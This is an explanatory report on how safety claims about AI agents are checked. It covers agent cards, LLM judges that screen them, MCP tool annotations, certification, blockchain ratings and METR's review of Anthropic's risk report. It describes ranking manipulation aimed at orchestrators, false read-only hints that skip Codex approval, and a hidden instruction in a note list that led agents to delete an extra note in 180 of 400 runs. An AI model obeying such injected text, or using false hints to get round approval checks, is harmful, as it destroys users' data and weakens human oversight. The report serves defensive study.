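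The malicious card advertised Einstein, an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies. Its vendor claimed 94.7% accuracy and unmatched features, and wrote that for such tasks "Einstein should be the top recommendation". That sentence is evidently meant to influence the orchestrator's choice, though it contains no command and could pass for advertising. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues class it as ranking manipulation, a category that also includes exaggerated claims and unsupported performance figures. It is perhaps surprising that only 28 of the 310 vendors had raised suspicion, given how much work such language can win.

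The sample is too small to estimate how common serious attacks are. It also comes from an early period, when few orchestrators were choosing among agents from unfamiliar vendors and a vendor had little to gain from manipulating an orchestrator.

### Language models as judges of cards

An orchestrator could have another language model inspect each card before its own model reads it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a system that does this, called SECCARD. One part uses fixed rules to add up points for superlatives, hidden characters, suspicious addresses and similar signs. The Einstein card was rated suspicious but not malicious under these rules. The other part gives the card's text to a judge, a language model with no tools or memory, which labels it benign, suspicious or malicious. A vendor who hides instructions in the card can mislead the judge into giving the wrong label but cannot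 make it take any action.

The researchers compared nine judges' verdicts with the human labels, counting both suspicious and malicious cards as untrusted. The table gives the researchers' percentages as numbers of cards.

| Judge | Untrusted cards flagged (of 28) | Benign cards flagged (of 282) | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 8% |
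| Mistral Nemo | 27 | 42 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24 | 48 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28 | 80 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 | 27 | 124 | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 82% |
| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 | 82% |

GPT-5.5's labels matched the human labels best across all three categories, but 14 of its 39 alarms were false. Some of these false alarms may be reasonable disagreements, since the two human labellers also disagreed about ten cards.

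A program that approved every card would make 28 errors, all of them missed cards. Only GPT-5.5, with 17 errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with 7, made fewer. This comparison treats missed cards and false alarms as equally bad, but a firm that handles payroll data might accept many false alarms to avoid one bad agent.

False alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms if untrusted cards were rarer. If 100 cards in 10,000 were untrusted and GPT-5.5 kept the same error rates, it would flag 89 of them and about 490 benign cards, so roughly 85% of its alarms would be false. Having a person review each alarm would remove much of the speed of automatic delegation. If the orchestrator instead rejected every flagged card, about one honest vendor in twenty would lose work.

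Because the real cards contained so few attacks, the researchers also made ten altered copies of each of 60 benign cards, one for every type of attack in their classification. GPT-5.5 detected 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had made the fewest errors on the real cards, flagged none of the originals but detected only 68.8% of the altered cards. On a separate set of 260 invented cards, detection ranged from 92.3% for GPT-5.5 to 25.8% for Mistral Nemo.

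The judges differed widely in how often they detected ranking manipulation, the type of alteration that resembles ordinary marketing. GPT-5.5 caught every card altered this way, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 75% and Phi-4 caught only 17%. An operator therefore can't assume that a judge that detects hidden instructions will also detect ranking manipulation.

### A plausible lie passes

These results measure how well a judge recognises manipulative wording. The people who labelled the real cards looked only at the text, and the researchers wrote the artificial attacks into the text. Nobody tested whether any of the 310 agents did what its vendor claimed, so the number of cards with false safety claims is unknown.

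The invented payroll card contains no superlatives or instructions, and its skills fit its purpose. A human labeller would probably call it benign, and so would a judge that agreed perfectly with human labellers. But the card's text would be the same whether or not the vendor had ever been audited, so the judge does not raise p, the chance of detection in the G − pL model, for this kind of lie. To detect the lie, someone would have to compare the card with the agent's behaviour or the auditor's records.

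Some lies can be detected from the card's text. A judge may detect that a supposed weather agent also offers to transfer cryptocurrency, or that a "read-only" agent lists a skill for deleting files. But a vendor can run the same judge on its own card before publishing and reword the card until it passes. Like a stricter P3P syntax check, the judge would catch careless vendors more easily than those that deceive deliberately.

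### Trust levels in identity tokens

If a vendor's own claims are poor evidence, someone else could make them. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes doing this through OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. An authorisation server confirms someone's identity and issues a signed token that other services can check. The proposal adds information about the agent to this token, including its type, model and provider, and an optional entry called `agent_trust_level`.

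The authorisation server sets this value when it issues the token, but the proposal does not define a scale or specify what evidence the server needs. The full definition is "Trust classification of the agent", and any string is valid. One server could use "high" for agents that have passed a security test, and another for agents whose vendors have paid their bills. If a vendor runs its own server, a "high" rating for its agent is still a self-declaration, even though it is signed.

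The relying party must verify the token and can confirm which server issued it and that nobody has altered it, but it has no procedure for verifying the trust level itself. Other parts of the proposal are much more precise. For example, a token can record a delegation chain, the series of people and agents that passed authority to the current agent. The relying party must check that the steps are in chronological order, that it trusts each issuer, and that no step grants more permissions than the delegator had. Software can perform these checks because the proposal defines what makes a chain valid.

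### Credentials from an issuer

A credential can make a narrower claim than a trust level. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, propose a system in which agents present credentials to each other before they start work. It has four roles:

- The *controller* creates the agent's cryptographic keys and records an identifier for it on a blockchain.
- The *issuer* checks claims about the agent, such as its permissions or capabilities, and signs them as credentials.
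- The *holder* is the agent itself, which keeps the credentials and presents them on request.
- The *verifier* is another agent, which checks the issuer's signature before it cooperates.

The verifier also sends a fresh random number, which the holder must sign together with the credential. An impostor who has copied the credential cannot do this without the holder's key. On an Ethereum test network, the operations took seconds and cost less than a dollar.

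Xu and colleagues recognise that an agent with a valid identity can still misrepresent what it can do. They cite a security analysis of A2A in which a malicious agent dominated task allocation by exaggerating its capabilities in its card. Credentials alone do not solve this, because they describe the agent at the time of issue. AgentDID therefore adds a challenge in which the agent must supply evidence of its current condition, including its context and workload. This helps a verifier avoid an agent that is overloaded or has lost track of the task. It is less useful for the payroll firm, which is mainly concerned with what the agent does with the files afterwards.

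The issuer of a credential that certifies an audit would set its value, and the verifier would check only the signature. Xu and colleagues assume in their security analysis that issuers do their job correctly. But TRUSTe could have issued credentials with valid signatures to every member whose annual review it skipped. An orchestrator would therefore need a list of trusted issuers, like the lists of certificate authorities that browsers use, and somebody would have to test those issuers and remove the ones that fail.

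## Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

Unlike A2A, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to tools, has dedicated fields for some safety claims. An MCP server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as searching a folder or sending an email. The client is the application the user works in, which runs the language model and forwards its tool calls to the server. Along with each tool's description, the server can send annotations, which are optional fields where the author states how the tool behaves. The client can apply a fixed rule to these fields without needing a model to interpret a sentence.

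### Four hints and their defaults

Four of the annotations are true-or-false hints about behaviour, and they have been the same since March 2025.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | Possible result of a falsely reassuring value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | The client lets the tool change files without asking |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add to them | True | The client shows no warning |
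| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | False | The client retries a payment after a timeout and pays twice |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True | The client trusts text that an attacker may have written |

If a tool's author leaves a field out, the client should assume the riskier value. A tool without annotations is therefore treated as one that may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. An author who forgets the annotations then causes unnecessary prompts rather than lost files. P3P had the opposite rule and treated an omission as a denial. An author has to write a false statement to mislead an MCP client, and a false statement is easier to hold against the author than an omission.

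Even an explicit annotation may be wrong, so *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, requires clients to "consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". Each client decides which servers to trust. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

### How one client decides whether to ask

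Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, uses the hints to decide when it needs the user's permission. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a tool with a destructive annotation always needs approval, even if it also has a read-only hint. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the default rule in Codex's source code, with these results:

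| Annotations on the tool | Does Codex ask the user? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Destructive, whatever else the author declares | Yes |
| Not destructive, other fields missing | Yes |
| Not destructive and not open-world | No |
| Read-only and not destructive | No |

Suppose the accounting firm installs a server for tidying its payroll folder, and one of the server's tools compresses old files and then deletes the originals. When Codex connects, it fetches the list of tools and their annotations. When the model later tries to call this tool, Codex checks the annotations before forwarding the call. If there are none, Codex shows an approval dialog and forwards the call only if the user agrees. If the author has marked the tool as read-only and not destructive, Codex forwards the call immediately, and the tool deletes the originals without the user's approval.

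The false hint also bypasses a second check. Codex users can have an automatic reviewer handle approval requests, but OpenAI says this reviewer evaluates only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, so it doesn't review calls that the annotations have already exempted from approval.

Codex catches tool authors who declare a tool both read-only and destructive, much as a check for conflicting tokens would have caught some false P3P policies. An author can avoid this check by declaring the tool read-only and non-destructive.

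### Most clients ignore the hints

Few clients rely on annotations as much as Codex does. Yao and colleagues examined the default settings of 41 open-source clients, comprising 25 applications and 16 agent toolkits. Seven ask the user for approval before ordinary tool calls, though one of them, the code editor VS Code, skips this step for tools marked read-only. Another client leaves the decision to a language model. By default, 32 clients, including all 16 toolkits, have no approval step. A false read-only hint therefore removes an approval step in Codex and VS Code, but makes no difference to approval in most of these clients.

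A truthful warning has no effect in those clients either. Yao and colleagues built a test server with a tool that deleted notes and was annotated as destructive. They asked agents to delete one note, but the list of notes that the agents read contained a hidden instruction to delete a second. Five inexpensive models, running through four of the toolkits, tried to delete the second note in 180 of 400 runs, and every attempt succeeded.

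Some server developers assume that the client will ask for confirmation before running a destructive tool. The developers of a server for the mapping program QGIS turned off the server's own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, have no server-side confirmation. App developers and Apple could similarly each assume that the other had checked a privacy label.

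Yao and colleagues measured the combined effect by pairing 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without anyone's approval. The figure fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, so users of those seven are better protected on average.

### Comparing descriptions with code

Researchers can check what a tool's author has written against the source code if the code is public. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, did this for 10,240 MCP servers from three marketplaces. Their software traced which functions in each server's code called which others. A language model then summarised what each chain of functions did and extracted the features described in the server's documentation, such as its README file. The software converted both into numerical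 vectors, which are similar for texts with similar meanings, and compared them to measure how much of the code's behaviour the documentation covered.

The documentation fully matched the code for 5,303 servers, and 3,544 more scored between 80% and 100%. Another 1,079 scored between 40% and 80%, and 314 scored below 40%. Li and colleagues treat the last two groups, 13.6% of the total, as substantial mismatches.

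They illustrate the possible harm with three servers:

- The documentation for `mcpx-py`, a development framework, did not mention a function that can terminate any process on the computer.
- `longport-mcp` offered access to a brokerage service without documenting that it could place and cancel real orders.
- `zerops-mcp` promised read-only access to GitHub, but its code contained a function that changed user information.

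The 13.6% figure is rough because Li and colleagues do not report testing their method against hand-labelled servers. They also deliberately ignored features that were documented but missing from the code, since they were studying hidden behaviour. A README is written mainly for people, while the model chooses a tool by its name, description and the inputs it accepts.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared each tool's description, which the model does see, with the tool's code. They asked a language model whether the two were consistent, then asked separately whether they were inconsistent, because the wording of the question affected the answer. If the answers disagreed, they used a third query to decide. The method flagged 1,907 (11.2%) of the 17,030 tools with usable descriptions, all from Python servers. More than a third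 of all the servers had at least one flagged tool.

Two people then checked 200 flagged tools and 200 unflagged ones. They found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches. If the rate of misses were the same among all the unflagged tools, about 380 mismatches would have been missed, and the true share would be about 13%. Shi and colleagues also rebuilt the method of Li and colleagues and ran it on the same sample, where it found only 90 of the 197 confirmed mismatches. This is partly because Shi and colleagues counted exaggerated features as mismatches, which the earlier method was designed to ignore.

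Exaggerated features were the most common type, at 35% of the flagged tools. These mostly waste the user's time. Undeclared side effects made up about a quarter of the flagged tools, or just under 3% of all tools with descriptions. One tool was described as converting PDFs on the user's computer but uploaded them to an outside service. Another saved a file as described but also changed its permissions.

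At least one tool's description contained an explicit false safety claim. It stated that the tool would ask for the user's approval before submitting an order to a cryptocurrency exchange, but the code submitted the order directly. A client or user who relied on that claim might see no need to add their own confirmation step. It is unclear from the code whether the developer lied or had not finished the feature.

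### How many annotations are false

Neither of these studies tested annotations, but several others have counted how many tools have them. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official registry and found that 26.0% had no annotations. But one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, 47.2% had none. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of the tools in a random sample of servers that run on the user's own machine. Of the 194 servers with tools in that sample, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none.

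These figures suggest that some authors may fill in annotations from a template without considering each tool. Trofimov and Novikov warn that the presence of a field is weak evidence that anyone chose its value. Only 3.1% of the tools in their census declared a destructive operation.

Yao and colleagues come closest to measuring false annotations. They calculated that the share of unapproved pairs would drop from 60.7% to 5.4% if every client asked for approval unless a tool's author had declared it read-only or non-destructive. The remaining pairs involve tools that the researchers considered destructive but whose authors had declared otherwise. Including tools that their search program had overlooked raises the figure to at least 10.6%.

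Some of those developers may have been right. Yao and colleagues counted sending a message or moving money as destructive, whereas `destructiveHint` distinguishes deleting or overwriting from adding. An email tool's developer could honestly declare it non-destructive, since sending an email deletes nothing. Two people who reviewed a sample of the study's labels also disagreed with 5 of the 56 that marked an action as destructive or harmless, each time judging the action less serious. The 5.4% figure is therefore not an error rate for annotations, but it shows how well a cautious default could work even with some unreliable labels.

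With that caution, the share of pairs in which the application asks the user for approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6% among tools that the search program wrongly flagged as destructive. People who see that many prompts may approve them without reading them.

### The dispute over unverified hints

MCP's designers knew from the start that they could not verify the annotations. In a March 2026 post, MCP's maintainers say that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. The designers compromised by calling all the fields hints and letting clients decide how much weight to give them.

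The maintainers defend tool annotations mainly by pointing to settings where the servers are already trusted. A company that runs its own MCP servers can base policy on annotations its own staff wrote. Software can also combine the hints with other evidence, for example by blocking tools marked as open-world once a session has read private data. The maintainers consider a hint worthwhile if it remains useful when some servers set it incorrectly. If a hint is useful only when it is true, they think it should instead be a contract that another part of the system enforces.

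Critics worry that people will trust the hints anyway. *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, a blog post by the developer gyorgy, complains that many server authors and client developers read annotations as a permission system, like Unix file permissions. Unlike file permissions, which the operating system enforces, an annotation is just something the server's author typed. The Model Context Protocol's official software documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, is stricter than the March post and tells clients never to base decisions about using tools on annotations from untrusted servers.

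The critics have the better argument about servers from unknown authors. A client that follows the defaults already treats a tool with no annotations as destructive, so marking it destructive changes nothing. The hints change the client's behaviour mainly when they mark a tool as safer than the default, and an untrustworthy author has reason to fake those hints. Most clients trust any server the user has installed, so the exception for trusted servers covers nearly all servers.

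The cautious defaults even give tool authors a reason to make reassuring claims. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex setting that lets tools read freely but asks before they write. Vaughan observes that the defaults push tool authors to add annotations so that their users see fewer prompts. A careless author gets the same benefit as a careful one. In the G − pL model, G is a smoother product, and p is low unless someone reads the code.

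### Checking tools before listing them

A registry could read each tool's code on behalf of its users. Shi and colleagues recommend that registries reject tools whose descriptions clearly don't match their code, require evidence for tools that can do serious damage, and show users which tools have passed. In *tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*, the vendor Stacklok likewise describes trustworthy annotations as a supply-chain problem, since clients need to know where a tool came from and who checked it.

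Registries have an advantage over Apple and Google, which would have to run an app to see what data it sends. Many MCP servers have public source code, which a reviewer could search for anything that writes, deletes or sends data. "Read-only" is also narrower than most descriptions, but it still needs a precise definition. Li and colleagues give the example of a tool whose main purpose is to look up a user's profile, but which also writes the time of each lookup to the database.

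The accuracy Shi and colleagues achieved would be good enough for a first screening. About 76 of the 1,907 tools they flagged (4%) would be false alarms, which people could review. Other scanners do worse. In a study of MCP security scanners cited by Afsar, people confirmed fewer than half of the sampled alerts. The workload is also growing, since the official registry gained about 195 servers a day between mid-July and late August 2026.

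Some evidence suggests that the choice of marketplace matters. In data from Li and colleagues, 22% of the servers on mcpmarket had substantial mismatches, compared with 14% on Smithery and 11% on MCP World. But the three may attract different kinds of servers, so these differences do not show that any marketplace's review process works.

Review has two larger gaps. The first is that a registry cannot confirm what code a remote server runs. About half of the servers that Afsar counted in the registry in August were available only as remote services, which run on the vendor's machines. A registry could ask for their code but could not tell from reading it whether the vendor runs the same code. The second is that a server can change after it passes review. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the protocol has no built-in way for a client to verify that a tool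 is still the one somebody approved. A server might also download part of its code each time it runs. Clients can reduce this risk by accepting only the exact version that the registry reviewed, but they then have to wait for another review whenever the author fixes a bug.

### Enforcing the claim

A client can avoid these problems by enforcing the claim itself. Suppose the accounting firm's payroll search tool runs on the firm's own computer and its author has marked it read-only. The client starts the server in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the operating system lets it read the payroll folder but not change anything there. If the tool tries to delete a file, the operating system blocks it and the call fails. A tool that only reads files works as before. The firm's files are equally safe whether the author told the truth, made a mistake or lied.

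Enforcement also changes the tool author's incentives. A false read-only claim no longer benefits the author, because the tool breaks when it tries to write. In the G − pL model, G is then zero or negative, so the result no longer depends on catching or punishing anyone. The client can still use the hint to determine which restrictions the tool should be able to work under. The hint becomes more like the technical fields on an agent card, where a wrong value soon causes an error.

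Some clients can already enforce restrictions with a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the agent runs without network access by default, and a sandbox enforced by the operating system typically confines it to the folder the user is working in. VS Code skips its approval prompt for tools marked read-only, which means relying on the word of the server's author. It also skips the prompt for servers running in a sandbox, whose restrictions the author cannot override.

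Sandboxing takes work to set up. A tool that only searches files may still need to save a temporary index, so it will fail unless the client provides a scratch folder. A read-only tool can also read the whole payroll and send it elsewhere unless the firm blocks the tool's network access too, which is impossible if the tool's purpose is to fetch web pages. Other hints are harder to enforce than `readOnlyHint`. An operating system can refuse all writes, but it cannot distinguish a mistaken repeat payment from a new one. Trofimov and Novikov point out that `idempotentHint` does not provide a key that a server could use to recognise a repeated request.

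For remote tools, the client can limit the credentials it gives them. If a remote reporting tool needs the firm's sales database, the firm can create a read-only login limited to the relevant tables. The database then rejects any attempt to write, regardless of the tool's annotations. The Agentic AI Foundation similarly recommends that people who run tool servers use credentials that reach only what the tools need, and separate paths for reading and writing.

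This works only while the firm controls the data, so it cannot protect payroll files already uploaded to a vendor's agent.

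## Agent vendors' safety disclosures, certificates and ratings

The accounting firm therefore has to choose its payroll vendor carefully before it uploads anything. It can consult the vendor's own safety documents, certificates from auditors and ratings from earlier customers.

### What the makers of 30 agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the public can find out about 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. It describes the agents as of 31 December 2025. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered more agents in less depth and used different inclusion criteria, so differences between the two editions' counts do not show a trend. In both editions, developers disclosed much more about what their agents can do than about safety.

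The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, 1,350 in total. Seven of the researchers divided the fields by expertise, so the same person judged a given field for every agent, and a second person reviewed each entry. They wrote "None" only if they had confirmed that something didn't exist, and "None found" if they could find no public information. They didn't test any agents, so the Index measures how much developers disclose rather than how safe their agents are.

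| What the public can find | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard, such as ISO 27001 for information security | 25 |
| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just the underlying model | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 entries in these fields (56%) were empty. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, and the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one.

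The compliance audits at the top of the table are relevant to the accounting firm because they cover issues such as who can open stored files. But they don't show whether a malicious instruction hidden in one payslip could make the agent send the other payslips elsewhere. For example, HubSpot, which makes the Breeze agents, lists several compliance certifications and names a company that tested its system by trying to break in, but it hasn't published the method or results.

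A vendor that publishes no safety results may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, found serious problems, or never looked for them. Customers can't easily avoid such vendors, because most vendors don't publish results. If the accounting firm insisted on seeing a developer's own safety results, it could choose from only five of the 30 agents.

Staufer and colleagues also gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. The other entries may have been accurate, but the low response also suggests that few vendors expected to lose customers over a gap in their safety record.

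### Certification under AIUC-1

Auditors can examine evidence that a vendor won't publish. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also set out to insure AI agents, wrote a certification standard for them called AIUC-1. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies with AIUC-1, the standard has 51 requirements covering privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Auditors review the company's operations once a year and test the agent at least once a quarter.

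Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, says that the auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before the vendor gets a certificate. For the accounting firm, the review of code and logs is the most valuable part, because it could show whether the agent keeps copies of payroll files, which the agent card can't establish.

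If an agent handles 5,000 adversarial prompts without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.06%, or 600 in a million. That limit doesn't apply to prompts unlike those in the test, which an attacker will look for.

Customers see much less than the auditor does. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop AIUC-1, lets certified companies add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their entries in its public registry. The mark shows that the agent passed, but not how many adversarial prompts succeeded. Vendors with the same mark may also differ considerably, because only 65 of the standard's 130 controls are mandatory.

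### An insurer's reasons to test

In most certification schemes the applicant pays the auditor, as TRUSTe's members did. An auditor that fails too many applicants may lose business to a more lenient one. Auditors also have an interest in promoting the standard they audit against. For example, Sensiba, which sells AIUC-1 audits, calls AIUC-1 "the most technically grounded certification available for AI agents today".

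An insurer has a stronger reason to test well than a company that only sells certificates, because the insurer pays when an agent causes a covered loss, while the certificate seller loses a fee whenever its test screens out a careless vendor. Suppose an insurer charges each certified vendor a premium of $30,000 a year for $1 million of cover. A careful vendor has a 1% chance of a full loss, so its expected claims are $10,000 and the insurer makes $20,000. A careless vendor has a 6% chance, so its expected claims are $60,000 and the insurer loses $30,000. If one applicant in five is careless and the insurer accepts everyone, it earns an average of $10,000 per applicant. A perfect test that screened out the careless ones would raise that average to $16,000, so the insurer should be willing to spend up to $6,000 per applicant on it.

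An insurer has this incentive only for losses that somebody discovers and claims for. If the payroll agent secretly keeps copies and nobody finds out, the insurer pays nothing, so it has little financial reason to look for that fault. The incentive also depends on who bears the loss. A company that arranges cover for a commission, while an insurer pays the claims, is in much the same position as a seller of seals.

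AIUC also has ties to the industry whose products it certifies. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC's founders came from organisations including Anthropic, which makes Claude, and that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in its $15 million seed round. Many agents run on Claude, so Anthropic has a commercial interest in those agents passing. This is a reason to want the test results published, though it isn't evidence of lenient testing.

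### When the model changes after the test

A certificate can also become inaccurate within a month after an auditor issues it. Most of the agents in the Index depend mainly on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and nine let customers choose between several companies' models. HubSpot's agents select an OpenAI model automatically. A customer's agent may therefore run on a model that the auditor never tested, even if the vendor hasn't changed its own code.

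Quarterly testing limits this problem. If a vendor switches models at a random time, the next test comes six and a half weeks later on average and 13 weeks later at most. With annual tests alone, the average wait would be six months. But an orchestrator can still send an agent thousands of tasks in six weeks.

The strictest solution would be a certificate that names the model version and lapses when the model changes. This could be expensive, because an agent that offers three models, each updated monthly, would need 36 tests a year instead of four. A cheaper rule might require a short retest after each update and a full test every quarter, but the short test could miss a fault that appears only in unusual tasks.

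### Customer ratings on a blockchain

Ratings can draw on every task an agent performs, so they could in principle reveal a change between audits. ERC-8004, which De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed, is a draft standard for recording such ratings on Ethereum, a public blockchain. It is meant to help agents from different organisations work together without already trusting each other, and it extends the A2A protocol. Singh (2026) and QuickNode's *What is ERC-8004?* describe its three registries:

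| Registry | What it records | Who supplies the information |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A unique token for each agent, with a link to its name, description and services | The agent's owner |
| Reputation | Feedback on the agent, each entry with a tag and a number | Clients, through their blockchain accounts ("wallets") |
| Validation | Requests to check the agent's work, and the resulting scores | Independent validators |

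The ERC-8004 standard stores raw feedback but doesn't define an overall score, so different services can calculate different scores from it (Antoine, 2026, *ERC-8004*). In Antoine's example, a customer is about to give a $15,000 job to an agent with 340 feedback entries and a 97% success rate, and has to ask who wrote those entries.

Suppose 330 of an agent's 340 ratings are positive. All 340 might come from different real customers. Or the agent might have had only 40 real customers, ten of whom complained, while the vendor submitted the other 300 ratings itself. A service that counts every rating would report 97% positive in both cases, while one that could identify the real customers would report 75% in the second.

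Creating a wallet is free, so one person can create 300 of them and leave fake feedback from each. If recording each entry costs ten cents in transaction fees, all 300 cost $30. If a service accepts feedback only from wallets that have paid the agent, the vendor can pay itself from wallets it controls and lose only the fees.

Because the feedback record is public, anyone can search it for signs of fake customers, such as hundreds of wallets that received their first funds from the same source. Fake customers are harder to spot than forged certificates, which outsiders can search for in Certificate Transparency logs. A forged certificate names a domain that its real owner will recognise, but a fake customer's entry can look exactly like a real one. Feedback is even harder to assess if the vendor pays genuine customers for it, for example by refunding part of the price after a good rating.

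The vendor can't delete bad feedback, but it can abandon the agent's identity and register a new one. It then loses the reputation it had built, which is part of L in the G − pL model. If $30 of fake feedback can replace that reputation, L becomes very small.

Even honest ratings leave out much of what the accounting firm needs to know. All 340 customers could truthfully give a good rating to an agent that copied every payslip it received, because none of them can see what the vendor keeps.

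### How a score outlives the model that earned it

An agent's blockchain identity stays the same when its vendor replaces the underlying model. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that neither this standard nor A2A includes the model in the agent's signature, even though changing the model can greatly change how an agent behaves.

Old ratings can hide a decline in an agent's performance for a long time. Suppose an agent has earned 330 positive ratings out of 340, and the vendor then switches to a cheaper model that succeeds only 70% of the time. After 100 more jobs, the agent has 400 positive ratings out of 440, or 91%. Its average doesn't fall to 80% until it has done 580 jobs with the new model.

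A service could count only the latest 50 ratings, which would reveal the decline after about 50 jobs. But a vendor could then control the whole score with only 50 fake ratings, and the score would vary more by chance. Clients could instead label each rating with the model version, so that each new version starts with no ratings. They would still have to rely on the vendor to tell them which version they had used.

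Agents can also change owners. Monad, a blockchain that supports the standard, describes agent identities as "persistent, transferable". A careless buyer can therefore acquire a careful vendor's agent along with its record, and use that record to attract customers who have no experience with the new owner. Some transfers are legitimate, such as those in the sale of a whole company. A rating service could mark the transfer date and show earlier feedback separately.

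### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic is a good test of what self-reporting can achieve, since its Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields of the Index. The company also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. The August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of part of the risk assessment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the August edition for disclosing much that Anthropic could have kept to itself, but his praise depends on presuming that the company is "not silently omitting the worst of it".

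METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, was able to compare the public report's section on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research with a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts the two. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

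Using the private figures, METR found that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate and would have passed a check for false statements, but it did not show how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

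### What METR could see and publish

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR therefore depended largely on records Anthropic chose to supply.

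METR published a wider assessment on the same day as its review. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index, METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other reasonable methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Readers can't narrow that range much, because METR also relied on evidence it couldn't publish.

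Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. They were still free to state their main conclusions about risk and to tell readers when a finding depended on redacted material. If they had not been free to say so, readers could have mistaken the published evidence for all the evidence behind the findings.

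An earlier review shows why a count of redactions can mislead. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing. But the reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report, so they had far less confidential evidence to disclose. The later team had stronger publication rights and much better access, yet the document it published was more heavily redacted.

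Anthropic says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. On 4 December 2026 Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, wrote to a British parliamentary committee to answer questions about the redactions. In the letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) argues that the missing information is commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepts that removing it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", but declines to give the committee the unredacted version.

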